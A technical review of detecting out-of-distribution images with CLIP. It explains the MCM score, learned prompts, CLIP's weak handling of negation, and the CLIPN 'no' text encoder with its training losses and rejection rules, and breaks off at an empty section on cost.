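# Negative prompts and a second text encoder for out-of-distribution detection with CLIP, and when they must be retrained

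## How CLIP is used to detect images of unknown classes

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an image belongs to none of the classes on a classifier's list. An ordinary classifier always chooses a class from its list, so one built to name pet breeds will assign a breed to a photograph of a tractor. An image is called in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a listed class and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The distinction matters most where a wrong label has consequences. For example, a driving system should alert the driver to an unidentified obstacle instead of labelling it as an ordinary object (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*).

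Much recent work on detecting images of unknown classes uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both images and texts into vectors, so that users can compare an image directly with the class names. From 2023 on, researchers tried to improve this comparison by also giving CLIP a description of what an image is not. Some learned "negative prompts", vectors that stand in for words such as "not a photo of a". One group trained a second text encoder for sentences containing "no". These methods need training, and several must be retrained when the list of classes changes. They all start from CLIP's similarity scores, and most researchers compare them with the same simple detection score on the same test.

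### The task and its two measures

A detector consists of a list of ID classes, a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the image as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. An accepted image then gets the label of its best-matching class.

Before CLIP, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) usually meant unlike the training data. That definition doesn't work for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because few kinds of image are absent from its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines OOD by the class names that the user supplies. A tiger is OOD for a classifier of household pets, even if CLIP's training data included many tigers, and becomes in-distribution if the user adds "tiger" to the list.

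Two metrics are used to measure how well a score separates ID from OOD images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, and it ranges from 50% for a score that carries no information to 100% for a perfect one.

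### Classification by class name

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that output vectors of the same dimension. The pair was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of $N$ image–text pairs ($N = 32{,}768$), which gives $N^2$ possible pairings of an image with a text. Training increased the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and decreased that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

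The similarity is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) observed in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that CLIP's similarities between images and class names mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3, so a difference of a few hundredths can be large.

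To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and passes the resulting sentence, the prompt, through the text encoder. This gives one vector per class. With $s_i$ for the cosine similarity between the image and class $i$, and $K$ classes in all, CLIP computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and predicts the class with the largest $p_i$. This function is the softmax, and $\tau$ is its temperature. A small temperature magnifies the differences between similarities, and a large one flattens them. CLIP's temperature is itself a product of training: Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and set a limit that kept it from falling below 0.01. A new classification task needs only a new list of names.

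The probabilities $p_i$ always add up to 1 over the listed names, so a classifier of birds has to label a picture of a tree as some bird.

### The MCM score, a cat and a tiger

The obvious detection score is the largest of the similarities $s_i$: if even the best name fits poorly, reject the image. Ming and colleagues found that this works for short lists of similar things and badly for long, varied ones, because the best matches of ID and OOD images then overlap. They noticed a second difference, though. An OOD image tends to have about the same similarity to every name, while an ID image has one name that stands out from the rest. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses this difference by taking the largest softmax value:

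$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Write $m$ for the best-matching class and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_m/\tau}$. The result is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne m} e^{-(s_m - s_j)/\tau}}$$

The score depends only on the gaps between the image's similarity to the best-matching class name and its similarities to the other names. Subtracting 0.05 from every similarity would therefore leave the score unchanged. This causes a problem, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose the ID classes are "cat", "dog" and "truck".

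| Image | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | MCM at $\tau = 0.01$ | MCM at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.3456 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.3468 |
| Small furry dog (ID) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3475 |

Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns the cat's gaps of 0.03 and 0.08 into 3 and 8, so its score is $1/(1 + e^{-3} + e^{-8}) \approx 0.95$. The tiger's gaps of 0.04 and 0.08 give a score of $1/(1 + e^{-4} + e^{-8}) \approx 0.98$. The tiger matches all three names less closely than the cat does, but it scores higher because the gap between its top two similarities is larger. Any threshold that accepts the cat therefore also accepts the tiger.

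Ming and colleagues used a default temperature of 1 rather than 0.01, and in 2022 they reported similar results for temperatures between 0.5 and 100. The last column shows that the tiger still scores slightly higher than the cat at $\tau = 1$. At this temperature the exponentials are nearly linear over such small gaps, so the score is close to $\frac{1}{K}(1 + s_m - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all the names. The tiger scores higher because its best match is 0.040 above its average, compared with 0.037 for the cat.

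The higher temperature does move the dog above the tiger. The dog's picture matches "cat" and "dog" equally well, and at 0.01 that tie alone lowers its score to 0.50. At 1, a tie for first place lowers the score very little. Near-ties are common with a thousand class names, many of them breeds of dog. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested a CLIP model with learned prompts on Caltech-101, a collection of varied object classes. They measured an average FPR95 of 26.40% at CLIP's own temperature, against 6.17% at a temperature chosen for detection.

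There is also a theorem behind the choice. In the 2022 paper Ming and colleagues proved that the softmax lets through no more OOD images than the plain maximum similarity does, provided that the temperature exceeds

$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda' + \delta - s_2)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ are the thresholds with and without the softmax, $s_2$ is the OOD image's second-best similarity, and $\delta$ is the most by which $s_2$ can exceed the average of all the similarities except the best. Using values read off their plots for a 100-class task, they got $T \approx 0.65$, below 1. But $T$ is sensitive to the threshold, because with $K = 100$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$ the denominator is only 0.1. A threshold of 0.0105 would have put $T$ at about 1.25. A 2022 measurement on the same task is better support than the bound, with the softmax at $\tau = 1$ lowering FPR95 by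 22.6 percentage points.

In the tiger example, no text in the list fits the image better than "cat", and adjusting the temperature can't change that. Suppose we add a fourth entry for things that are none of the three classes, and its similarity is 0.27 to the tiger and 0.23 to the cat. If this entry counts in the sum but can't be the winner, the tiger's score at $\tau = 0.01$ falls from 0.98 to 0.27, while the cat's stays at 0.95. The entry can be an ordinary word chosen because it is unlike the class names (a negative label) or a learned negative prompt. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found in real data that ID images match their best class name more closely than OOD images do, on average, and that the two groups separate better when the score also includes the similarity to a prompt such as "an unrelated object".

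### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

Lee and colleagues also found that this kind of detection is robust to image noise but sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same sensitivity in plain classification. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, they found that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech-101 by more than 5 percentage points, and they proposed learning the prompt instead of choosing its words by hand.

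A text encoder does not work on words directly. It first looks up a vector for each word or part of a word, 512 numbers long in the CLIP models they used. The method of Zhou and colleagues, Context Optimization or CoOp, drops the words around the class name and puts $M$ free vectors in their place:

$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\text{CLASS}_i]$$

The vectors start out random. For each labelled training image, CoOp runs these prompts through the text encoder, computes the probabilities $p_i$ as before, and takes the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is small when the correct class gets most of the probability. CoOp backpropagates this loss through the text encoder to update the vectors $[V]_1, \dots, [V]_M$, keeping both encoders frozen. A few images per class are enough because CoOp learns so few parameters. In 2021, with 16 images per class, it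 beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points of accuracy on average over 11 datasets.

CoOp comes in two forms. In the shared form, every class name gets the same context vectors, so with $M = 16$ there are 8,192 parameters to learn, regardless of the number of classes. In the class-specific form, each class has its own context vectors, so a thousand classes need about 8.2 million parameters. A class added later has no learned context vectors in this form.

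Even shared context vectors overfit the classes they were trained on. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, trained CoOp on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested it on the others. CoOp averaged 82.69% accuracy on the training classes, compared with 69.34% for plain CLIP with hand-written prompts, but only 63.22% on the new classes, where CLIP reached 74.22%. Their variant, CoCoOp, uses a small network to compute a vector from each image's features and adds it to every context vector, so the prompt changes from image to image. In the same tests, CoCoOp raised accuracy on new classes to 71.69%, but it trained more slowly than CoOp and was 2 points less accurate on the training classes.

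CoOp and CoCoOp learn positive prompts, which are meant to match images of their class, and neither includes OOD detection in its training. Methods that learn negative prompts reuse the same prompt-learning technique but change what the learned vectors must match.

### The ImageNet-1K test

Most papers in this field report results on one test, which Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, put together. The ID classes are those of ImageNet-1K, a dataset of a thousand kinds of animals and objects. The OOD images come from four other collections, with categories that overlap ImageNet's removed:

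- iNaturalist, photographs of living things, from which Huang and Li took 10,000 images of 110 kinds of plants;
- SUN, a database of scenes, cut down to 50 categories;
- Places, also scenes, with 10,000 images from 50 categories;
- Textures, 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns, used whole.

Methods are usually compared with the 2022 results of Ming and colleagues, who used CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, with no further training.

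| OOD set | FPR95, largest similarity | FPR95, MCM | AUROC, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 61.66% | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 64.39% | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 63.67% | 44.69% | 89.77% |
| Textures | 86.61% | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| Average | 69.08% | 42.74% | 90.77% |

The softmax removes more than a third of the false acceptances, but at a threshold that keeps 95% of the ImageNet pictures, over 40% of the OOD pictures still pass. Most of the difficulty comes from the length and variety of the list of ImageNet classes. With the car models of the Stanford-Cars dataset as ID classes, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 0.08% in 2022, and the plain maximum similarity did equally well.

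Learned positive prompts lower the average FPR95 further. In 2023, Ming and Li combined CoOp with MCM, using 16 images per ImageNet class, and got 37.74% with the same CLIP-B/16. A negative-prompt method that trains on 16 images per class and reports 35%, for example, would improve on untrained MCM by nearly 8 points, but on positive prompts trained with the same images by less than 3.

The test has known weaknesses. Miyai and colleagues point out that its OOD classes are far in meaning from ImageNet's, which may make them easy to tell apart, and that newer work therefore splits ImageNet itself into known and unknown classes. But classes that are far in meaning are not always easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues classify Textures as "far" OOD data, yet MCM does worst on it. Lee and colleagues explain this by noting that the Textures images lie close to those of ImageNet in a two-dimensional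 projection of CLIP's vectors. Some of the supposed OOD images also show ImageNet classes, so the test penalises a detector for correctly accepting them.

The test, model and baseline are nevertheless still in use. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) presents MCM as a representative CLIP score. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes MCM among its baselines and uses CLIP-B/16 by default. Its own method, however, adds 10,000 negative labels to the class names and uses a temperature of 0.01.

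### "Zero-shot" and "training-free"

"Zero-shot" and "training-free" mean different things in this literature. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean applying CLIP to a dataset it had not been trained for. In OOD detection, the term has a narrower meaning. Miyai and colleagues define a zero-shot method as one that uses no images of the ID classes, either in training or when it runs. A few-shot method uses a small number of them. A method is training-free if it adds no training step to the released CLIP model, on any data. Both zero-shot and few-shot methods exist in training-free and trained forms.

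| | Training-free | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot** | MCM | CLIPN, which adds a "no" text encoder trained on general captioned images |
| **Few-shot** | Dual-Adapter, which stores features of a few ID images and compares new images with them | CoOp with MCM |

In 2022, Ming and colleagues encouraged the confusion between "zero-shot" and "training-free" by listing MCM as a zero-shot method and defining this as "no training required". MCM needs no training, but CLIPN was trained on captions, which took considerable computation even though none of it involved the ID dataset. Comparing the two as zero-shot methods is fair with respect to ID images but ignores the computation used to train CLIPN.

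Setting the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) images pass requires some ID images to measure on, both for trained methods and for the untrained MCM.

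## Why CLIP misreads "not a photo of a cat"

In the example with "cat", "dog" and "truck", CLIP classified the tiger as a cat because no other text on the list matched it better. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, attribute such errors to the difference between classification and detection. Pointed ears are enough to tell a cat from a horse, but to tell a cat from everything else, a model must also detect when other features of a cat are missing. The tiger's ears raise its score for the prompt "a photo of a cat", and the cat features it lacks don't lower that score.

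In 2024 Nie and colleagues found that CLIP matched "not a photo of a cat" more closely to a photo of a cat than to a photo of a tiger. A model that handled negation correctly would do the opposite, because the sentence is true of the tiger and false of the cat. A detector could then subtract this similarity from the one for "a photo of a cat", which would require one more sentence per class but no training. With CLIP, the subtraction would remove part of the difference that the detector relies on.

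### Tests of a handwritten "not"

In their 2024 tests, they gave CLIP one picture and two sentences, and used a softmax to turn the two similarities into probabilities. For a picture of an elephant, "a photo of an elephant" got a probability of 1.00 and "a photo of a dog" got 0.00. "Not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog" then got the same probabilities, 1.00 and 0.00, although only "not a photo of a dog" is true.

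The word "not" has some effect on CLIP's scores. For a picture that showed neither a dog nor a cat, CLIP gave "a photo of a dog" 0.71 and "a photo of a cat" 0.29. Changing the second sentence to "not a photo of a cat" raised its score to 0.66 and lowered the dog sentence's score to 0.34. The new sentence is true of the picture, so the result looks like comprehension.

Converting the probabilities back into similarities suggests otherwise. With two sentences, the softmax gives

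$$s_1 - s_2 = \tau \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Assuming a temperature of 0.01, the similarity score for "cat" was 0.009 lower than for "dog", and the score for "not cat" was 0.007 higher than for "dog", so "not" added about 0.016. In three more of the 2024 examples, it added between 0.019 and 0.041. The class name usually had a larger effect. On a picture of a cat, "not a photo of a cat" scored 0.046 higher than "not a photo of an elephant". Naming what is in the picture seems to raise a sentence's score more than including "not" does, so when neither name fits, "not" determines which sentence scores higher.

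This also accounts for a larger result that seems to favour CLIP. In 2024 Nie and colleagues took images from the four OOD collections of the ImageNet-1K test and, for each ImageNet class, compared "a photo of a [class]" with "not a photo of a [class]". CLIP mostly chose the "not" sentence, which was always correct because the images belong to none of the classes. A model that favoured any sentence containing "not" would have done just as well, and the count included no ImageNet images on which such a model would have failed.

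Two other tests include both images where the negated sentence is true and images where it is false. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is wearing glasses. For each attribute, CLIP had to choose between a sentence that affirmed it and one that denied it. CLIP averaged 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model picks the correct ImageNet class out of a thousand 73.4% of the time. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) used pairs such as "There are people" and "There are no people", with the negated sentence true in about half of them. CLIP chose correctly in 68.6% of cases. It therefore does better than a model that always favours "not", but not nearly well enough to build a detector on.

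Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, ran a similar check before training their "no" text encoder. They took the dog images from CIFAR-10 and plotted their similarities to four kinds of text: dog, cat, "no" dog and "no" cat. The similarities to dog and "no" cat should have been high and the other two low, but for the original CLIP all four distributions overlap. However, the plot pools many images, so the correct texts could still score higher than the wrong ones on each individual image. The elephant test is more direct evidence, though it uses very few pictures.

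### Captions as bags of words

Nie and colleagues suspected that CLIP misreads negation because of how it was trained, and cited *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). A bag of words is a text treated as a collection of words, without order or grammar. In the 2022 tests, CLIP had to choose which of two sentences matched an image, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". It chose correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

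One explanation is that contrastive training rarely requires a model to understand negation. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's true caption from the others in the batch. If the caption is "a beach with no people", "beach" will usually be enough, because the batch is unlikely to also contain "a beach full of people". In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of captions in two standard datasets and found that most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before. A model can therefore get a low training loss without learning any grammar, so training puts little pressure on it to do so.

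They did not test negation, but later work on training data extends their argument to it. Park and colleagues counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, and found them in only 0.70% of its 414 million captions. People seldom caption a photo with what it doesn't show, and many of the captions that contain negation words don't describe what is absent from the picture, such as one on how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

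"Bag of words" is only roughly right, because CLIP's text encoder captures more than the matching uses. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP did little better than guessing when it had to match a picture to "orange square and blue triangle" or to the same words with the colours swapped. Yet a linear classifier could tell from the text vector alone, almost without error, which object had which colour. Their study did not cover negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate captions from their negated versions and reached at least 99% accuracy in the fourth layer of three CLIP text encoders. This doesn't show that the encoders capture what is being negated, because the classifier can succeed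 just by detecting a word like "no".

### The limit of a single text vector

More negated captions might not be enough. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that contrastive training can teach a text vector to ignore a negated object but not to penalise it. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two images that differ only in that one also contains a dog. Let $\alpha > 0$ be the strength of "dog" in the vector of that image, and $\beta$ the weight that the text vector gives to "dog". Then

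$$s(\text{cat only}) - s(\text{cat and dog}) = -\alpha\beta$$

The ranking is right only if $\beta$ is negative. But the training images with this caption contain no dogs, so $\alpha = 0$ for them, and pulling image and caption together does not push $\beta$ below zero. Since the text vector has a fixed length, any weight on "dog" leaves less for other concepts, so the best value is $\beta = 0$.

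The proof assumes that each concept has its own direction at right angles to the others, and that an image can't contain a negative amount of any concept. It also covers only the half of the training objective that pulls true pairs together. Kim and colleagues argue that the other half, which pushes false pairs apart, tends to teach the model one general shift for all negated text. That would fit the small contribution attributed to "not" in the 2024 examples.

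*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a broader proof that no set of vectors in a CLIP-like space can meet three conditions for negation at once. An OOD detector needs only one of them, that "not x" must match images of x less than images of anything else. A text vector pointing directly away from images of x meets this condition, so the proof doesn't rule out learned negative prompts. Kim and colleagues' argument doesn't rule them out either, because the training losses for negative prompts and for CLIPN push a negative text away from images of its own class.

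### Larger tests, and newer models

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, the most widely used test of negation. It has 79,000 examples. In one task, a model searches for images using queries that mention something absent from the image as well as something in it. In another, it picks the true description of an image from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The descriptions say that one object is present, that one is absent, or both, and a language model rewords them so that they don't all follow a template.

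On images from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the true description was affirmative and 3% when it was a denial. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured 69.1% and 6.8% on images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and *HANCLIP* (2026) gives nearly the same figures. The scores on denials are far below chance because the wrong answers name something visible in the picture, which raises their similarity to it. For a picture with a dog and no car, the correct description is "this image does not include a car", but "this image does not include a dog" gets the higher similarity.

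Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with image encoders from 86 million to 632 million parameters and found that larger models did no better on these questions. The newer SigLIP and AIMV2 were no better than CLIP. In 2026, Kim and colleagues gave a large version of SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, the query "a car is present but no traffic light", and all of the top five images contained a traffic light. By contrast, Sammani and colleagues rely on Qwen3-VL, a model that generates text about an image, to judge whether an object is present in a retrieved picture.

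### How far the repairs go

Researchers have either retrained CLIP on negated captions or left it unchanged and scored negated text differently. The table gives accuracy on NegBench's four-choice questions about COCO images. The starting values differ because some methods start from OpenAI's CLIP, which scores about 39%, and others from an open version trained on the LAION-2B dataset, which scores about 25%.

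| Repair | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary captions | 39.2% | 34.7% | Alhamoud and colleagues |
| Training on negated captions | 39.2% | 47.3% | Alhamoud and colleagues |
| Training on negated captions and four-way questions | 39.2% | 54.4% | Alhamoud and colleagues |
| Removing the negated object from the text vector | 24.4% | 70.0% | Kim and colleagues |
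| The same, with a penalty if the object is in the image | 24.4% | 79.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| Rewriting negated text as affirmative queries | 24.8% | 82.4% | Pokhrel and colleagues |

Alhamoud and colleagues trained on tens of millions of generated negated captions, and the model still got nearly half the questions wrong. The best of their three results comes from training on questions in the same format as the test. In image search, negated captions raised the share of searches with the right image in the top five from 48.0% to 57.8%, but ordinary captions alone raised it to 54.5%, so only part of the gain can be credited to negation.

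Sammani and colleagues found much the same when they used Qwen3-VL to check first whether the top image for each query showed the right scene, and then whether the negated object was absent. The top image passed both checks for 40.3% of queries with the original CLIP, 43.8% with a model trained on the negated captions of Alhamoud and colleagues, and 53.1% with NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained on captions with swapped words. But NegCLIP's lead comes from finding the right scene more often. Among images with the right scene, the negated object was absent in about 85% for CLIP and 86% for NegCLIP.

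Training on smaller datasets has improved results on easier tests. Park and colleagues made NegationCLIP by retraining only the text encoder on 229,000 image–caption pairs. With CLIP-B/16, this raised accuracy on pairs like "There are people" and "There are no people" from 69.5% to 80.5% and hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. Such training can also fail. Alhamoud and colleagues found that an earlier model, ConCLIP, gives nearly the same vector to all negated captions, whichever object is negated. This would make "not a cat" and "not a dog" interchangeable for OOD detection.

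The methods at the bottom of the table do best, and they don't teach CLIP what "no" means. A separate program finds the negated phrase, CLIP measures how well the image matches the object named in it, and a formula lowers the score if the match is strong. When the whole description is a denial, Pokhrel and colleagues use

$$R = 2c - e$$

where $e$ is the evidence for the denied object and $c$ a fixed reference value. Their 82.4% comes from a variant that also compares the four answers with one another.

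This works for image search, but it adds little to OOD detection. The formula's score for "not a photo of a cat" falls exactly as the evidence for a cat rises, and a detector already has that evidence from "a photo of a cat". Negative text was meant to pick up features of the tiger that the positive prompt misses, so it has to match something other than the absence of a cat.

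## Training a second text encoder to say "no"

CLIPN ("CLIP saying no"), a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, gives every class a negative text and trains that text to match images of other things. A picture of a tiger should then match the negative text for "cat" more closely than it matches "a photo of a cat". Wang and colleagues designed the method for images like the tiger, which lie close to one class and far from the others.

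### Two frozen encoders and a trainable one

CLIPN has three networks: an image encoder, a text encoder and a "no" text encoder. The first two come from an open CLIP model trained on LAION-2B and stay frozen. The "no" encoder starts as a copy of the text encoder, but training changes its weights. For each class, the text encoder encodes an ordinary prompt and the "no" encoder encodes a negated one, giving each image two similarities per class. CLIPN picks the class from the ordinary similarities alone, so it labels accepted images exactly as the original CLIP would.

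The training data are captioned images from the web, and each caption needs a negated version. Wang and colleagues wrote a pool of templates such as "a photo without {}" and "a photo not containing {}", and drew one at random each time they used a caption. For example, the negated version of "a dog on a beach" might be "a photo without a dog on a beach".

In a second version of CLIPN, 16 learned vectors replace the negative words. CLIPN trains these vectors on general captions, together with the "no" encoder. The user later replaces the caption with a class name. CoOp also learns prompt vectors, but it trains them on images of the ID classes and keeps the encoders frozen.

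The "no" encoder receives only negated text, so it never has to distinguish a negated sentence from an affirmative one. It can work without learning what "no" means, and in the second version the word doesn't appear in its input. It only has to turn a description into a vector that matches images the description doesn't fit, which is much easier than handling negation in general. CLIPN's success at detection would therefore not be evidence that the model can interpret a query such as "a cat without a dog".

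### The image–text loss

Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $s_{ij}^{no}$ the similarity between image $i$ and the negation of caption $j$. A softmax over these two numbers gives the probability that the negation is the better match:

$$p_{ij}^{no} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}^{no}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s_{ij}^{no}/\tau}}$$

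The temperature $\tau$ is learnable. "A photo without a dog on a beach" is false of the dog photo, so this probability should be near 0 for an image and its own caption. The same sentence is true of a photo of a red bus elsewhere in the batch, although it is irrelevant to the bus. For such mismatched pairs the probability should be near 1. The loss penalises departures from both targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{itbo} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log(1 - p_{ii}^{no}) - \frac{1}{N^2 - N}\sum_{i \ne j}\log p_{ij}^{no}$$

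Wang and colleagues call it the image-text binary-opposite loss. It averages over the true pairs and the mismatched pairs separately, so the two groups count equally. Otherwise, the 2,048 true pairs in one of their batches would have little effect next to the 4.2 million mismatched pairs.

Suppose the dog photo has a similarity of 0.30 to its caption and 0.26 to the negation. At a temperature of 0.01, its "no" probability is $1/(1 + e^{4}) \approx 0.02$. If the bus photo has similarities of 0.12 and 0.15 to the same two texts, its "no" probability is $1/(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$. Both probabilities are close to their targets. The bus photo's "no" probability is high even though the negation matches the photo poorly, because the caption matches it even less well.

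An image's similarity to the negated caption therefore works as a threshold for its similarity to the original caption. MCM has no such threshold, so lowering an image's similarity to every class name by 0.05 doesn't change its MCM score. In CLIPN, the same change raises every "no" probability.

The threshold also has a simple geometric form. Write $f_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $g_j$ for that of caption $j$ and $g_j^{no}$ for that of its negation, all scaled to length 1. Then

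$$s_{ij} - s_{ij}^{no} = f_i \cdot (g_j - g_j^{no})$$

The caption is the better match when this number is positive. In effect, the two text encoders together produce a linear yes-or-no classifier for any description, without an image of the thing described.

Ordinary contrastive training lets a model ignore negation. CLIPN's loss prevents this by making the model choose between a caption and its negation. For example, if both contain "dog" and "beach", the model can't use those words to tell which one matches the image.

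The loss treats each caption as false of every other image in the batch, which is only approximately true. Two photos of dogs on beaches can be in the same batch, and the loss then rewards the wrong answer. Short, generic captions should cause this more often than detailed ones. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how often it happens.

### The text loss

A second loss pushes each caption and its negation apart. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and they reach that distance when they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues print the loss as

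$$\mathcal{L}_{tso} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(2 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g_i - g_i^{no} \rVert_2\Big)$$

and state that it falls to 0 when all pairs are opposite. The printed formula doesn't do this. With $N$ distances of 2 it gives $(2 - 2N)/N$, which is close to −2 for a large batch. The statement is correct only if the 2 stands inside the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tso} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2 - \lVert g_i - g_i^{no} \rVert_2\big)$$

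The error doesn't affect training because the two formulas differ only by the constant $2 - 2/N$, so they have the same gradient. The total loss adds the image–text loss and the text loss with equal weights.

A text loss of zero would ruin the detector. If the negation of "cat" pointed in exactly the opposite direction from "cat", its similarity to any image would be the negative of that image's similarity to "cat". CLIP's similarities between images and class names are mostly positive, so "cat" would score higher than its negation on nearly every image, including the tiger. The "no" probability would also rank images in the same order as the plain similarity, so the second encoder would add no information.

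The image–text loss prevents this by training the negated prompt to be more similar than the original prompt to mismatched images. The text loss lengthens the difference vector $g_j - g_j^{no}$, and the image–text loss sets its direction. A longer vector widens the gap between the image's similarities to the two prompts, which pushes the "no" probability closer to 0 or 1.

### Two rules for rejecting an image

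To use CLIPN on a new list of $C$ classes, the user passes each class name through both text encoders. For each image, CLIPN computes the usual class probabilities $p_j$, which sum to 1 over the $C$ classes, and a separate "no" probability $p_j^{no}$ for each class. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to combine these probabilities.

The "competing-to-win" rule considers only the class $m$ with the highest class probability. Its score is

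$$S_{ctw} = 1 - p_m^{no}$$

and the rule accepts the image if the score is at least 0.5, which means that the ordinary text for that class matches at least as well as the negative one.

The "agreeing-to-differ" rule uses all the classes. It reduces each class probability according to the "no" probability for that class and assigns what is left over to an extra, unknown class:

$$p_{C+1} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{C}(1 - p_j^{no})\,p_j$$

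Its score is $S_{atd} = 1 - p_{C+1}$. The rule rejects the image if the unknown class has a higher probability than every listed class had before the reduction.

The rules can disagree. Suppose an image has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and "no" probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Competing-to-win uses only the first class, whose "no" probability of 0.4 gives a score of 0.6, so it accepts the image. Agreeing-to-differ keeps $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.35$ for the three classes and assigns the remaining 0.65 to the unknown class. Since 0.65 is more than 0.5, it rejects the image. Wang and colleagues added this rule for such cases, where the leading class is barely ahead and relying on it alone is risky.

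They can also disagree in the opposite direction, as in the tiger example. At a temperature of 0.01, the class probability for "cat" was 0.98 for the tiger image and 0.95 for the cat image. Suppose the negative text for "cat" has a similarity of 0.28 to the tiger image and 0.25 to the cat image, and the "no" probabilities for "dog" and "truck" are close to 1 for both images.

| Image | Highest class probability | Its "no" probability | Unknown class | Competing-to-win | Agreeing-to-differ |
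|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a narrow lead | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | accepts | rejects |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | rejects | accepts |
| Cat (ID) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | accepts | accepts |

Agreeing-to-differ accepts the tiger because 0.88 is less than 0.98. When one class has nearly all the probability, this rule can almost never reject the image, however well the negative text matches. The flaw is in the cutoff, not the score, which is 0.12 for the tiger and 0.91 for the cat. Any threshold between those two values would separate them.

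Wang and colleagues call both rules "threshold-free" because each has a built-in cutoff, either 0.5 or the highest class probability. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the scores, so the benchmark results below do not test these cutoffs.

In a small experiment with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, Wang and colleagues in 2023 counted the OOD images that each method accepted as ID. A fixed threshold on the largest softmax value let through 666 images at 0.5, 410 at 0.7 and 171 at 0.9. Agreeing-to-differ let through 45. However, they do not report how many ID images each method rejected, and a detector can lower its count of accepted OOD images by rejecting more images of every kind.

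### What training and running CLIPN cost

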